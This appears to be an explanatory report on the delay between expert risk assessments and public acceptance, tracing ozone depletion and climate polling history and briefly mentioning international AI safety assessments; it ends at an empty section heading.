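# The Lag Between Scientific Risk Assessment and Public Acceptance, from Ozone and Climate to AI

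## What is a scientific risk assessment, and what counts as the public accepting it?

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research by an appointed group of experts to inform public decisions. Governments have commissioned such reviews on the ozone layer, climate change and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The experts report to governments first. The public learns of the findings later and in pieces, and people may take years to accept them, accept them without understanding them, or divide over them by party. The lag is the time from a finding's publication in an assessment until a stated share of the public accepts it.

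The length of that lag now matters in practice for AI, because one argument for slowing the development of the most capable systems is that extra time would let scientific agreement reach the public before views harden. Ozone and climate are older cases, with decades of assessments to compare. To compare the lags, we need to define scientific assessment and public acceptance the same way in each case.

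### How an assessment differs from a study

In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies compared eight assessments of global environmental change, including the ozone and climate series. It defined assessments as "collective, deliberative processes by which experts review, analyze, and synthesize scientific knowledge" to meet the needs of people who face a decision. An assessment is broader than a single study, such as Charles David Keeling's research at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where he sampled the air from the late 1950s and found that the concentration of carbon dioxide was rising. In 1979 the US National Research Council published an assessment of the existing research, which reached the joint judgement that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C.

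The body that commissions an assessment gives it a mandate and usually funds it. That body is most often part of a government or, for an international assessment, a group of governments. Experts in the field write the assessment, and other experts review the drafts.

The committee argued that because an assessment's writers aim at agreement, the criteria for judging a scientific experiment or democratic policymaking do not fit it. It took three other criteria from earlier scholarship. Fellow experts must regard the work as technically sound, people with a stake in the outcome must regard the process as fair, and decision-makers must receive the findings when they need them and in terms they can use. None of these criteria requires the public to believe the findings. The committee judged success by whether the findings were used in decisions, and conceded that even this is hard to establish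 because economic and political pressures affect the same decisions. The main audience is often federal officials, with the public as one possible further audience. An assessment can therefore do its job well while most citizens have never heard of it, and slow public acceptance is weak evidence that the experts did their work badly.

### The ozone, climate and AI series

The ozone assessments are required by the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls ozone-depleting chemicals. Article 6, quoted in the Montreal Protocol Assessment Panels' *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*, obliges the member states to assess those controls at least every four years from 1990 onwards. The states convene panels of experts, who must report back to them, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. The 2022 edition was the tenth, according to the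 International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The executive summary of the next edition is already out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for the full report.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its reports. The IPCC does no research of its own and does not tell policymakers what action to take (IPCC, 2024). Before a report is published, government delegates go through its summary line by line with the scientists (Livingston, *Reports*).

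The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain mandated the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reviews existing research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, including some nominated by governments, but the writing team kept full discretion over the text.

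A second series of AI assessments has since begun. A United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026 and plans its next annual report in time for a meeting in May 2027. Anyone who measures a lag for AI therefore has to say which assessment they are counting from.

All these bodies depend on other people's research, but an assessment can also prompt new studies. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate in 2015, they asked the IPCC for a special report on warming of 1.5°C. Too little research existed on that exact figure. As Livingston recounts, the IPCC called on researchers to produce new studies and set a cut-off date for publishing them, so the assessment helped create part of the literature it reviewed.

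### When the clock starts

The IPCC has completed six assessment cycles. Working Group I has covered the physical science in each one. Working Group II now covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means limiting climate change itself. Since the second cycle, a shorter Synthesis Report has combined findings from the three volumes. The table gives the months of official approval, as Livingston lists them.

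| Cycle | Years | Working Group I report | Synthesis Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1988–1990 | May 1990 | none |
| Second | 1990–1995 | November 1995 | December 1995 |
| Third | 1995–2001 | January 2001 | September 2001 |
| Fourth | 2001–2007 | February 2007 | November 2007 |
| Fifth | 2007–2014 | September 2013 | October 2014 |
| Sixth | 2014–2023 | August 2021 | March 2023 |

The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023. The volumes of each IPCC report come out months apart, so even a lag measured from a single report depends on which volume it is measured from. In the sixth cycle, the synthesis came out 19 months after the physical science volume.

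The larger ambiguity comes from warnings issued before 1990. The National Academies committee traced official warnings about carbon dioxide back to 1965, when science advisers to the US president found a sound basis for linking its rising concentration to human activity and expected warming to follow. The 1979 estimate came next, and in 1985 an international conference at Villach in Austria announced a consensus that the first half of the twenty-first century could bring a larger rise in temperature than any in human history. Counting from 1965 makes every climate lag 25 years longer than counting from the first IPCC report. Either date can be right, depending on whether the lag is meant to start with a warning to a single government or with the first report of a standing international body.

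### Six meanings of acceptance

Public acceptance is harder to measure. "The public accepts the science" can describe people who have heard a headline or people who would pay higher fuel taxes because of it. Nisbet and Myers (2007) faced this problem in *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming*, which reviewed hundreds of questions from more than 70 surveys. They sorted the results under headings that included awareness, understanding of causes, perceived agreement among experts, concern, and support for policy in light of its costs. This report also separates belief in the finding from understanding of it, which gives six measures. The table illustrates them with invented questions about the finding that emissions from coal, oil and gas are warming the climate.

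| Measure | A question that would test it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard that these emissions may warm the climate? | Whether the person believes it |
| Belief | Do you think that they are warming the climate? | Whether science, party or last summer's weather led to the belief |
| Perceived consensus | What share of climate scientists think so? | Whether the person trusts those scientists |
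| Understanding | How do the emissions cause warming? | Whether the person thinks the effect is large |
| Concern | How worried are you about it? | What the person would give up to prevent it |
| Support for action | Would you back a tax on these fuels? | Whether the finding is the reason |

Perceived consensus is the share of experts a person thinks agree on a finding, which can be far from the actual share. People can believe a finding and still misjudge this share, as many Americans did for years with global warming. A Big Think commentary on the Nisbet and Myers study reported that a strong majority of Americans said global warming was real and carbon dioxide was a cause, while the public remained unsure whether most scientists agreed. Krosnick, Malka and Yeager noted in a Boston Review essay that for at least ten years majorities of Americans had thought experts substantially disagreed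 about whether global warming exists. Most Americans had therefore accepted the climate assessments if acceptance means believing the finding, but not if it means perceiving a consensus.

Support for action can also differ from belief in the science. Cap and trade is a policy under which a government limits total emissions and lets firms trade permits within the limit. Krosnick and colleagues found that support for it rose only when people learned that such a programme had already worked under the US Clean Air Act. Since that information is about the policy rather than the climate, a poll that finds weak support for a climate measure may reflect doubts about the measure among people who accept that the climate is warming. Someone might also favour a fuel tax to cut traffic or reduce oil imports without believing the climate science. People therefore do not all satisfy the six measures in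 the same order.

The length of the lag can depend greatly on how acceptance is measured. Suppose that in 2000 an official panel concludes that a common paint solvent damages hearing. Newspapers cover the report heavily, and by 2002 half of adults have heard of the danger. But manufacturers dispute the finding for years, and it takes until 2020 for half of adults to know that nearly all hearing specialists agree with the panel. The lag is two years if measured by awareness and twenty if measured by perceived consensus.

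The lag depends on what share of the public must accept a finding, as well as on how acceptance is measured. If an assessment publishes a finding in year *T*₀, and the share of the public accepting it on a given measure first reaches *s* in year *T*, the lag is *T* − *T*₀. Belief in the solvent's danger might have a lag of six years with *s* at 50%. With *s* at 80%, the lag might be fifteen years, or undefined because belief levels off at 70%. Acceptance can also reach *s* and later fall below it, but the formula uses only the year it first reached *s* and doesn't show the decline.

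### Sorting and polarisation

A national average can hide a division by party. Suppose a country is split evenly between two parties, and half of each party accepts a finding. Ten years later, 75% of the first party and 25% of the second accept it. The national figure is still 50%, so a poll that reported only the total would show no change. But party now predicts belief: guessing a person's view from their party would have been right 50% of the time at first, and would now be right 75% of the time.

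This is partisan sorting, in which supporters of each party come to hold their party's position. It can happen in two ways that produce the same poll results. People can change their minds about the science, with 250 people in the first party coming to accept the finding and 250 in the second coming to reject it. Or they can keep their views and switch parties, with 250 doubters moving from the first party to the second and 250 believers moving the other way. Researchers can distinguish the two only by surveying the same people year after year.

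Polarisation is a movement of opinions towards opposite extremes. Abrams and Fiorina (2015), in *Party Sorting*, describe it as the extremes growing at the expense of the middle. A yes-or-no question cannot detect this because it offers no middle answer. Suppose 20% of people are sure the finding is true, 20% are sure it is false and 60% are unsure. If the first two groups grow to 40% each and the unsure group shrinks to 20%, opinion has polarised. If the proportions are the same in both parties, this has happened without any sorting.

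Political scientists disagree about how far sorting and polarisation differ in practice. In *Has the American Public Polarized?*, Morris Fiorina finds no evidence that the American public at large has polarised, meaning that its middle has shrunk, though he agrees that it has sorted. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he adds that the middle still exists but is unwelcome in either party, and that ordinary voters are much less sorted than the political class. *America's Polarized Public* (2013), a reply to Fiorina in The American Interest, treats sorting and polarisation as two sides of one phenomenon and places the trend among the large majority of Americans, not only a small minority of activists. Part of its evidence is that party has become more closely tied to ideology and to positions on specific issues. On Fiorina's definition, that evidence establishes sorting but not polarisation.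 How deeply ordinary voters have sorted is a question of fact that separate definitions do not settle.

Sorting affects the lag more than one might expect from its arithmetic. In the two-party example above, the first party reaches a 75% threshold after ten years, while the second has moved further from it.

 

A single national lag would describe neither party.

### Limits of the record

Most long series of opinion polls on these subjects are American. Having two dominant parties makes sorting by party easy to see and perhaps more likely, so a pattern found in the United States may not hold in a country with many parties or only one.

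Pollsters also change their questions. A person who thinks the warming is natural will answer yes to "Is the earth getting warmer?" and no to "Are human activities the main cause of warming?" If a polling firm switched from the first question to the second, belief would appear to drop suddenly. Trends are most reliable where the same firm has asked similar samples the same question for years, and few series meet that standard on all six measures. Breakdowns by party are even less complete. The Big Think commentary acknowledges that the Nisbet and Myers review has none, and uses Gallup and Pew polls from 2007 to show the party divide.

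Polls rarely began before the first assessment appeared. The earliest surveys that Nisbet and Myers collected date from about twenty years before 2007, a few years before the first IPCC report but well after the American assessments of 1965 and 1979. Without a poll from before the warning, we can't know how many people already believed it. If the first poll is taken eight years after an assessment and finds that 60% accept its finding, the lag to 50% could be anything up to eight years. The AI series, by contrast, is too recent to show a long lag. Its first edition came out in January 2025, so by October 2026 no lag longer than 21 months could have ended.

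## How quickly did the public accept the science of ozone depletion?

Ozone about 10 to 20 miles above the ground shields living things from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and foam packaging, release chlorine there, which destroys ozone. In the mid-1970s, the use of CFCs in sprays fell sharply in the United States and the federal government banned most of what remained, before anyone had established that ozone was being lost. News coverage was then sparse until 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The length of the lag depends on whether it is measured from the mid-1970s or from 1985, and on whether acceptance means a change in shopping, concern or understanding.

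### Spray cans, 1974 to 1978

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in Nature explaining how CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The gases drift upwards unchanged until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart, and each freed chlorine atom can then destroy thousands of ozone molecules. They drew on other researchers' measurements and known chemistry, and had not observed any damage themselves. Rowland expected a tenth of the ozone layer to disappear within 50 years if CFC production kept growing by 9% a year, according to Science News' *Freon*.

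Congress held hearings before the end of the year. In November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans. ELR's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) shows that early campaigners tied the issue to cancer. The following June, Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Johnson Wax told customers that its cans would carry a label promising no fluorocarbons "claimed to harm the ozone layer", according to SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*. The word "claimed" let shoppers choose the can without first deciding whether the chemists were right.

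Non-essential sprays, such as deodorants and hair products, accounted for over half of the world's CFC releases, compared with less than 1% for home refrigeration, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*. In the United States, CFC use in sprays fell well before the law required it. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reported that CFC releases from aerosols fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. These figures measure propellant, not cans sold or buyers' beliefs. Some manufacturers had begun switching to other propellants before 1974, and others switched when they saw a ban coming. The figures therefore show that industry responded quickly, but public belief is only one likely cause.

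People who followed the news in those years heard contradictory accounts of what experts thought. In January 1975 the US Department of Transportation released the summary of a large study of supersonic aircraft, whose scientists had concluded that exhaust from a big fleet would seriously threaten the ozone layer. *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the programme's manager and his staff had rewritten the summary without telling the scientists. The new version emphasised the small effect of about 30 aircraft, and a widely reprinted news agency story reported that the study had refuted the danger. The CFC industry also ran a publicity campaign. A public relations man who worked on it later said it was meant to gain time to find another propellant, according to the *Notes* to *The Parrot and the Igloo*.

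Regulators were waiting for the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1975, the federal IMOS task force had recommended that the government restrict CFCs, possibly by January 1978, if the Academy confirmed the threat. The Academy published two linked reports in September 1976. In the first, a panel of scientists estimated that releases at current rates would eventually destroy between 2% and 20% of the world's ozone, most likely about 7%. In the second, a committee made one recommendation for selective regulation once the science was firmer, allowing no more than two years for this, and another against any decision to regulate at that time. Oppenheimer and colleagues note that this advice led to conflicting headlines the next day, with the New York Times reporting that scientists backed new curbs on aerosols and a Washington paper that a science body opposed a ban.

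The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency began work at once, and in October 1976 they proposed a phase-out of "non-essential" CFC sprays. In 1977 they ordered warning labels, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission said were meant to encourage shoppers to cut back voluntarily in the meantime. The three agencies issued their final order in March 1978, and the phase-out began that October.

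British scientists had reached similar conclusions, but British ministers made the opposite decision and did not impose a ban. In a 1976 British report, a model predicted an 8% loss of ozone after a hundred years. The officials who wrote the policy part of the report observed that the resulting 16% rise in ultraviolet radiation was no worse than moving from the north of England to the south, and saw no need for hasty action. In 1979 the scientists reported general agreement that continued emissions would deplete ozone by 5% to 20%. Despite this agreement, the officials again decided against strict regulation.

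### Estimates that rose and fell

The Academy kept revising its estimate after the ban. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the estimate had more than doubled. NJIT gives the two later estimates, which were much lower.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2–20%, most likely about 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

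The political scientist Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, describes a steady decline in estimates of ozone depletion from 15–18% in 1976. That figure conflicts with the Academy panel's own best estimate, as reported by Oppenheimer and colleagues, and with Jacobs, who put the 1976 figure at 7.5%. The estimate rose and then fell, so nobody following it in 1979 could have known which way it would move next.

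Much of the change in estimates of ozone loss came from revisions to the chemistry used in the models. Chlorine nitrate, for example, locks up chlorine and so protects ozone. Early in 1976 Rowland and his colleagues found that it might last longer in the stratosphere than they had assumed, which would mean less damage. The Academy delayed its report for months to take account of this, and warned that if the compound proved less important than it seemed, the loss could be up to 1.85 times the best estimate of 7%, or about 13%.

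To lay readers, such revisions could look like scientists changing their minds about whether the danger existed. In March 1984 the Christian Science Monitor wrote that the successive reductions suggested the United States had banned the sprays "more out of fear than foresight". By then, few people were reading about ozone. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites a count of newspaper stories from the official UN history. The New York Times ran about 20 in 1982, and ten leading newspapers together ran fewer than that in every other year from 1977 to 1985. The low estimates of the early 1980s therefore reached mainly officials, companies and the most attentive readers.

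### The hole, the treaty and DuPont, 1985 to 1988

By 1985 a new international assessment was nearly complete. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA and other bodies sponsored it, and more than 150 scientists from 11 countries wrote its three volumes, published in 1986. Every model they ran showed ozone at an altitude of 40 km falling by about 40% or more if CFC releases continued at the 1980 rate. This figure is for a single altitude, so it is not comparable with the Academy's figures for all the ozone overhead. The policy scholar Edward Parson, whom Oppenheimer and colleagues quote, argues that the assessment was hard to attack because nearly all the leading researchers took part. It then influenced policy mainly through its finding that growth in CFC use would probably cause significant ozone loss.

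In October 1984, Joe Farman's British team detected a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica during the southern spring, which none of these models had predicted. Eight months earlier, the Academy had lowered its estimate of the eventual global loss to 2–4%. Farman's paper appeared in Nature in May 1985, and NASA satellite images confirmed the ozone hole that August.

The models had left out reactions on solid surfaces. Chlorine in the stratosphere is bound up much of the time in chlorine nitrate and hydrochloric acid, which react with each other slowly as gases but very quickly on a surface. Molina's group had seen the fast reaction in the laboratory but attributed it to the Teflon in their equipment, because they knew of no suitable surfaces abundant enough in the stratosphere. Thin clouds of ice particles form there in the extreme cold of the polar winter. After the ozone hole was discovered,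 chemists repeated their tests at about −78°C, the temperature of those clouds, and found conditions that favoured the reaction.

An expedition in 1986 produced evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, and a second confirmed it in 1987. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Meanwhile, the Ozone Trends Panel was reanalysing almost all the ground and satellite records to find out whether ozone was falling elsewhere. Earlier analysts had averaged readings across the world and the year, which hid losses that varied with latitude and season. The panel examined the data station by station and month by month. It detected a significant loss over the populated Northern Hemisphere for the first time and attributed the loss to human emissions.

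The panel released its summary on 15 March 1988. Eleven days earlier, the chief executive of DuPont, the leading American producer of CFCs, had said there was no evidence yet of a significant threat. On 18 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs within ten years. The release probably determined when DuPont made that decision, but the company may have seen the evidence earlier. Oppenheimer and colleagues point out that one of its scientists sat on the panel, sworn to secrecy, and that NASA reports had included the results months before.

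### Did policy wait for scientific agreement?

Pielke argues that political action came well before consensus. The American ban took effect before the Academy's second report. The Vienna Convention, which committed countries to research and set up the later negotiations, opened for signature in March 1985, two months before Farman published. Even when the EPA proposed rules to carry out the Montreal Protocol, it said it was assuming that the Antarctic hole had nothing to do with CFCs.

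Estimates of the size of the ozone loss ranged widely for a decade. Scientists agreed much more that CFCs would deplete ozone if emissions continued. The US National Academy of Sciences supported that conclusion in 1976, and British scientists reported it as the general view in 1979. Governments acted on it without waiting for agreement on the size of the loss. They also began with cheap measures. The Vienna negotiators failed to agree on any controls, the American aerosol ban exempted essential uses, and countries have tightened the Montreal Protocol repeatedly since 1987. The finding that ozone was already disappearing over populated areas came after the first commitments and before the stronger ones.

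### What the polls recorded

Polls show that concern about ozone depletion became fairly widespread during the 1980s. Kasperson reports in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness* that when pollsters asked Americans in 1983, 1984 and 1985 to name environmental problems that worried them, ozone depletion did not appear among the answers. In a national Roper poll in December 1987 and January 1988, 47% considered the destruction of the ozone layer very serious, compared with 36% for acid rain and 33% for the greenhouse effect.

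The two results measure different things. An open question tests salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind, whereas the Roper interviewers named each problem and asked people to rate it. Someone who never thought about ozone in 1984 might still have called the problem very serious if prompted. The size of the increase is therefore unknown, although some increase is likely after two years of heavy coverage of the hole.

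The share of the public rating ozone depletion very serious in the Roper poll had still not reached 50% more than 11 years after the Academy's 1976 report, or about two years after the experts finished the 1985 assessment. If the threshold is 40%, the lag from 1976 was at most 11 years, and possibly far shorter if concern had peaked during the spray-can scare and then faded. The United States had already signed the treaty by the time of this poll. Pielke adds that ozone ranked only fourteenth of the poll's 28 problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and concludes that governments can act on an issue that is not a top public priority. The dates support him, but the public was hardly indifferent, since nearly half rated the problem very serious.

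The ozone hole may have changed public opinion, but its effect cannot be separated from other influences without a prompted ozone question asked shortly before May 1985 and again shortly after. The hole resembled a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a risk, although only its discovery was sudden. The loss had built up unnoticed, and most people saw it on a coloured satellite map. The treaty was also in the news just before the Roper interviews, and concern about environmental problems of every kind was rising, as the polling firm Cambridge Reports found when it compared 1987 with 1989.

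### Ungar's explanation and its rivals

*Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), by the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, gives two reasons why ozone loss caught on with the public and climate change did not. People could understand ozone loss through what Ungar called bridging metaphors, images already familiar from popular culture, such as a protective shield with a hole in it. Ozone loss also became a "hot crisis", a risk that felt immediate and concrete and mattered in daily life, because more ultraviolet light meant more skin cancer.

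Ungar's own counts contradict a simpler explanation, that ozone got more publicity. As summarised in *The key role of causal explanation in the climate change issue* (Pongiglione, 2012), climate change received twice as many stories as ozone on the evening news of the three main American television networks, as much space in the New York Times, and more than twice as many congressional hearings and publications.

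Studies of schoolchildren are consistent with the idea that metaphors helped people understand ozone depletion. In a British study published in 1994, 80% of 1,701 pupils aged 11 to 16 knew that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. About 70% of the youngest and 90% of the oldest knew that a thinner layer would let through more ultraviolet light and make skin cancer more likely. Swedish researchers found that secondary pupils were confused about what ozone was but easily understood the idea of a barrier that had worn thin. The researchers thought the greenhouse effect was harder to understand because it requires several concepts, including radiation and wavelength. But these pupils had grown up hearing about the ozone hole, and some had presumably studied it at school, so the results cannot show whether the metaphor alone explains their understanding or how quickly adults learned in the 1980s.

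The spray-can episode helps test the theory because it happened before anyone knew of an ozone hole. The shield and the threat of cancer were already common images, though the predicted increase in cases was modest. According to Time's *Environment Ozone Alert*, health authorities expected a 7% loss of ozone to add about 200 cases of malignant melanoma a year to the existing 8,400 among Americans, along with more cases of other skin cancers. If Ungar is right, a threatened shield and a personal danger were enough to worry people, and the hole later made the image stronger.

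His theory explains less well what people and governments did, for which there are several rival explanations. The first is that acting was easy. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is There a Hole in the Ozone Layer of Your Climate Change?*, points out that giving up CFC sprays required no real change in how anyone lived. A shopper who was only slightly worried could switch to a pump or a different propellant, so we can't infer from the fall in CFC use how strongly people believed the science. Pongiglione treats the growth in sunscreen sales as another sign that people had understood the danger. But one of the Australian sun-protection campaigns she cites began in 1980, five years before the hole became known, and people have good reason to avoid sunburn even under an intact ozone layer.

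Substitutes and a small number of producers also made agreement easier. DuPont held about a quarter of the world market. It had identified a replacement for its main CFC by 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, and by 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market". Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, counted only 38 producers worldwide and said they could all be put in one room. But DuPont had its substitute for more than a decade before it moved to give up CFCs in March 1988, so the availability of a substitute cannot by itself explain the timing. Political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which firms would not develop substitutes without regulation and many officials would not regulate without the promise of substitutes.

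Partisanship is the hardest rival explanation to test. Republican presidents were in office when the federal task force called for restrictions in 1975 and when the United States signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and a Democrat was in office for the ban of 1978. Republican voters therefore had little reason to see ozone as the other party's cause. A government of the right did not guarantee support, however. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's first environment secretary introduced the 1979 report in a more sceptical tone than his Labour predecessor had used in 1976. Testing whether American voters followed their leaders would require polls on ozone broken down by party, but the Roper figures that Kasperson reports are national totals.

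The explanations seem to cover different parts of the case. Ungar's most convincingly accounts for why so many people could say what was wrong with the ozone layer and why it mattered to them. Cheap alternatives and a small industry better explain why action was quick, and they would have helped even if the public had understood much less.

### What people misunderstood

The image of a hole made ozone depletion easy to understand, but it also misled people about climate change. Many came to believe that the hole heats the earth by letting in extra sunlight. Meira Cartea reports that in Spanish surveys, 59% of respondents in 2000 and 71.1% in 2013 thought it completely or probably true that climate change is a consequence of the hole in the ozone layer. The 2013 figure comes from home interviews with a representative sample of 1,300 adults. The summary of his article puts the figure at about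 eight in ten, but the survey series in the article supports about seven in ten.

Ozone depletion and climate change are related, although the ozone hole is not the cause of climate change. CFCs destroy ozone and are also greenhouse gases, though they add much less to warming than carbon dioxide does. Greenhouse gases keep heat in the lower atmosphere and so cool the stratosphere, which can slow the recovery of the ozone layer.

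Meira Cartea attributes the public's confusion of ozone depletion with climate change to the order in which people heard of them. Ozone became a public issue about a decade before climate change. When people heard about a second kind of damage to the atmosphere, also caused by industrial gases, they saved effort by reusing their understanding of the first. Much of the Spanish public also thought cancer was the main health threat from climate change, which suggests that they had carried over everything they understood about ozone depletion, including its consequences. Steven Brechin thought the confusion was fading internationally, but the Spanish figures showed it increasing.

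The experts who wrote the ozone assessments knew that the public had questions and doubts about the science. According to NOAA, the 1998 assessment had a section of common questions that included "Does ozone depletion cause climate change?" Later editions expanded the section to twenty questions, including whether CFCs are too heavy to reach the stratosphere and whether volcanoes are to blame for ozone depletion. Robert Watson, who led many of the assessments, joked that he had wanted to call it "Twenty Dumb Questions". Oppenheimer and colleagues note that ordinary people were unlikely to have thought of these objections on their own, and trace them to industry groups and think tanks that disputed the science.

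By the earlier measures, a large part of the public came to believe the finding and worry about it without fully understanding it. The confusion did little harm to ozone policy, since a person who thought CFCs were heating the planet still had a reason to stop using them. It matters more for climate policy, because the same person might conclude that avoiding spray cans would stop global warming.

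### Why later opposition did not spread

Attacks on the ozone science continued after governments had acted. *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, said that predictions had "fluctuated wildly" and that by 1984 the Academy had concluded that total ozone might increase. In September 1995 a subcommittee of the Republican-controlled House of Representatives held a hearing at which critics disputed the case against CFCs. The following month Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, another pioneer of ozone research.

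The critics' timing was poor. DuPont had announced its withdrawal seven years earlier and had replacements to sell, so the largest producer had little to gain from reopening the argument. Consumers had already changed their sprays, so voters who decided the sceptics were right would have had almost nothing to regain. By contrast, climate policy, on which the parties later became widely divided, affects fuel and electricity that people still buy every week.

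This explanation fits the sequence of events, but the evidence for it is that no public split was visible, which is weaker than repeated polls by party would be. The scientists themselves did not assume that the issue would stay free of political conflict. Watson did almost no work on the 2006 assessment and asked his colleagues to remove his name. They persuaded him to leave it on because they feared that any sign of a change in leadership would give the George W. Bush administration a chance to install its own choice.

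## How quickly did the public accept the climate assessments, and where did it split by party?

Climate change, unlike ozone, has a long run of American polls broken down by party. Nationally, 61% of Americans blamed warming mainly on human pollution in 2001, and 64% did in 2026. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that between 2001 and March 2026 the share rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans.

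### Belief before the split, 1988 to 1997

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the summer of 1988, when the worst drought in 50 years led reporters to ask whether the greenhouse effect was to blame. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* credits a few outspoken scientists with making the public fully aware of the problem that summer. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) recounts that officials under President George H. W. Bush opposed a climate treaty in 1989, which set off an argument in the media over whether warming was happening. Attention soon faded as the drought ended and the Exxon Valdez oil spill gave reporters another environmental story.

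In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC found that the warming so far was about as large as models predicted but also within the range of natural variation. It expected that detecting human-caused warming with certainty would take another ten years or more.

Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they personally worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. In 1990, Democrats, Republicans and independents gave virtually the same answers on all six. Members of Congress had been voting along party lines on the environment since at least the 1970s, but that division had not spread to their voters. Questions about policy were a partial exception. Guber cites research from 1998 in which liberals and conservatives worried about the environment to much the same degree but disagreed about what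 to do, especially when a question mentioned taxes or government spending.

In November 1995 governments approved the IPCC's second report on the physical science, which concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. The New York Times had reported in September that experts now considered human activity a likely cause of the warming. By the autumn of 1997, 77% of Americans thought the world's temperature had probably been rising over the previous hundred years. Measured by belief that warming is happening, the lag from the report to 50% acceptance was less than two years, and half the public may well have believed it before the report came out.

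Concern was much lower. In the same 1997 survey, 61% thought global warming would be bad, but only 33% expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious problem for the country, compared with 76% for crime.

### The Kyoto campaign

On 6 October 1997 President Bill Clinton's administration began a campaign to win public support for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions that governments were due to negotiate in Japan that December. The campaign opened with a televised White House conference. The administration told Americans that scientists agreed global warming was real and caused by humans. Many prominent Republicans and conservatives expressed doubt, and business groups paid for advertisements. The number of stories on global warming on four television networks rose from 12 between July and September to 224 between October and December, while newspaper stories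 rose from 214 to 519.

The campaign gave researchers a natural experiment, since they had not arranged it but could survey people before and after it. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser telephoned 688 adults in the three weeks before the conference, then asked a separate sample of 725 the same questions between 20 December and 13 February.

People had noticed the debate. The share who remembered seeing a television news story about global warming in the previous four months rose from 38% to 50%, and the share who had given the issue at least a moderate amount of thought rose from 54% to 65%. On average, though, beliefs about warming hardly changed. The share who believed the world had been warming went from 77% to 79%, and the share who believed it would warm in future went from 74% to 75%. The share who said they knew a lot or a moderate amount about the issue did not change significantly either.

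Strong supporters of the two parties, however, moved apart on every question for which the study gives their answers.

| Share agreeing | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 73%, 87% | 68%, 69% | 5, 18 |
| It will warm in future | 75%, 77% | 66%, 55% | 9, 22 |
| The government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88%, 94% | 84%, 80% | 4, 14 |
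| Countries receiving US aid should have to cut pollution | 74%, 84% | 67%, 70% | 7, 14 |

Krosnick and colleagues write in summary that Democrats moved towards the administration's view while Republicans moved away from it. That describes the second and third rows well. But on whether the world had already warmed, nearly all the movement was among Democrats, and on foreign aid both groups moved in the same direction at different speeds.

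The groups behind these gaps were small. If strong Democrats and strong Republicans each made up a sixth of the two samples, each group had only about 115 people per survey, and chance alone could change the gap between them by some 16 points from one survey to the next. A widening of 13 points on a single question would then be weak evidence of a real change. The widening of all four gaps is stronger evidence, although the same people answered all four questions, so the results are not independent. The surveys also had no comparison group of Americans who missed the campaign.

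With those reservations, the study suggests that committed partisans can begin to divide along party lines within a few months, while the national average looks stable. The parties' supporters as a whole took longer to divide. When Gallup asked in 1998 whether the effects of global warming had already begun, 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said yes, according to Guber. Gallup worded its question differently from the Kyoto surveys, so the results do not contradict each other.

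### How the gap opened, 1998 to 2010

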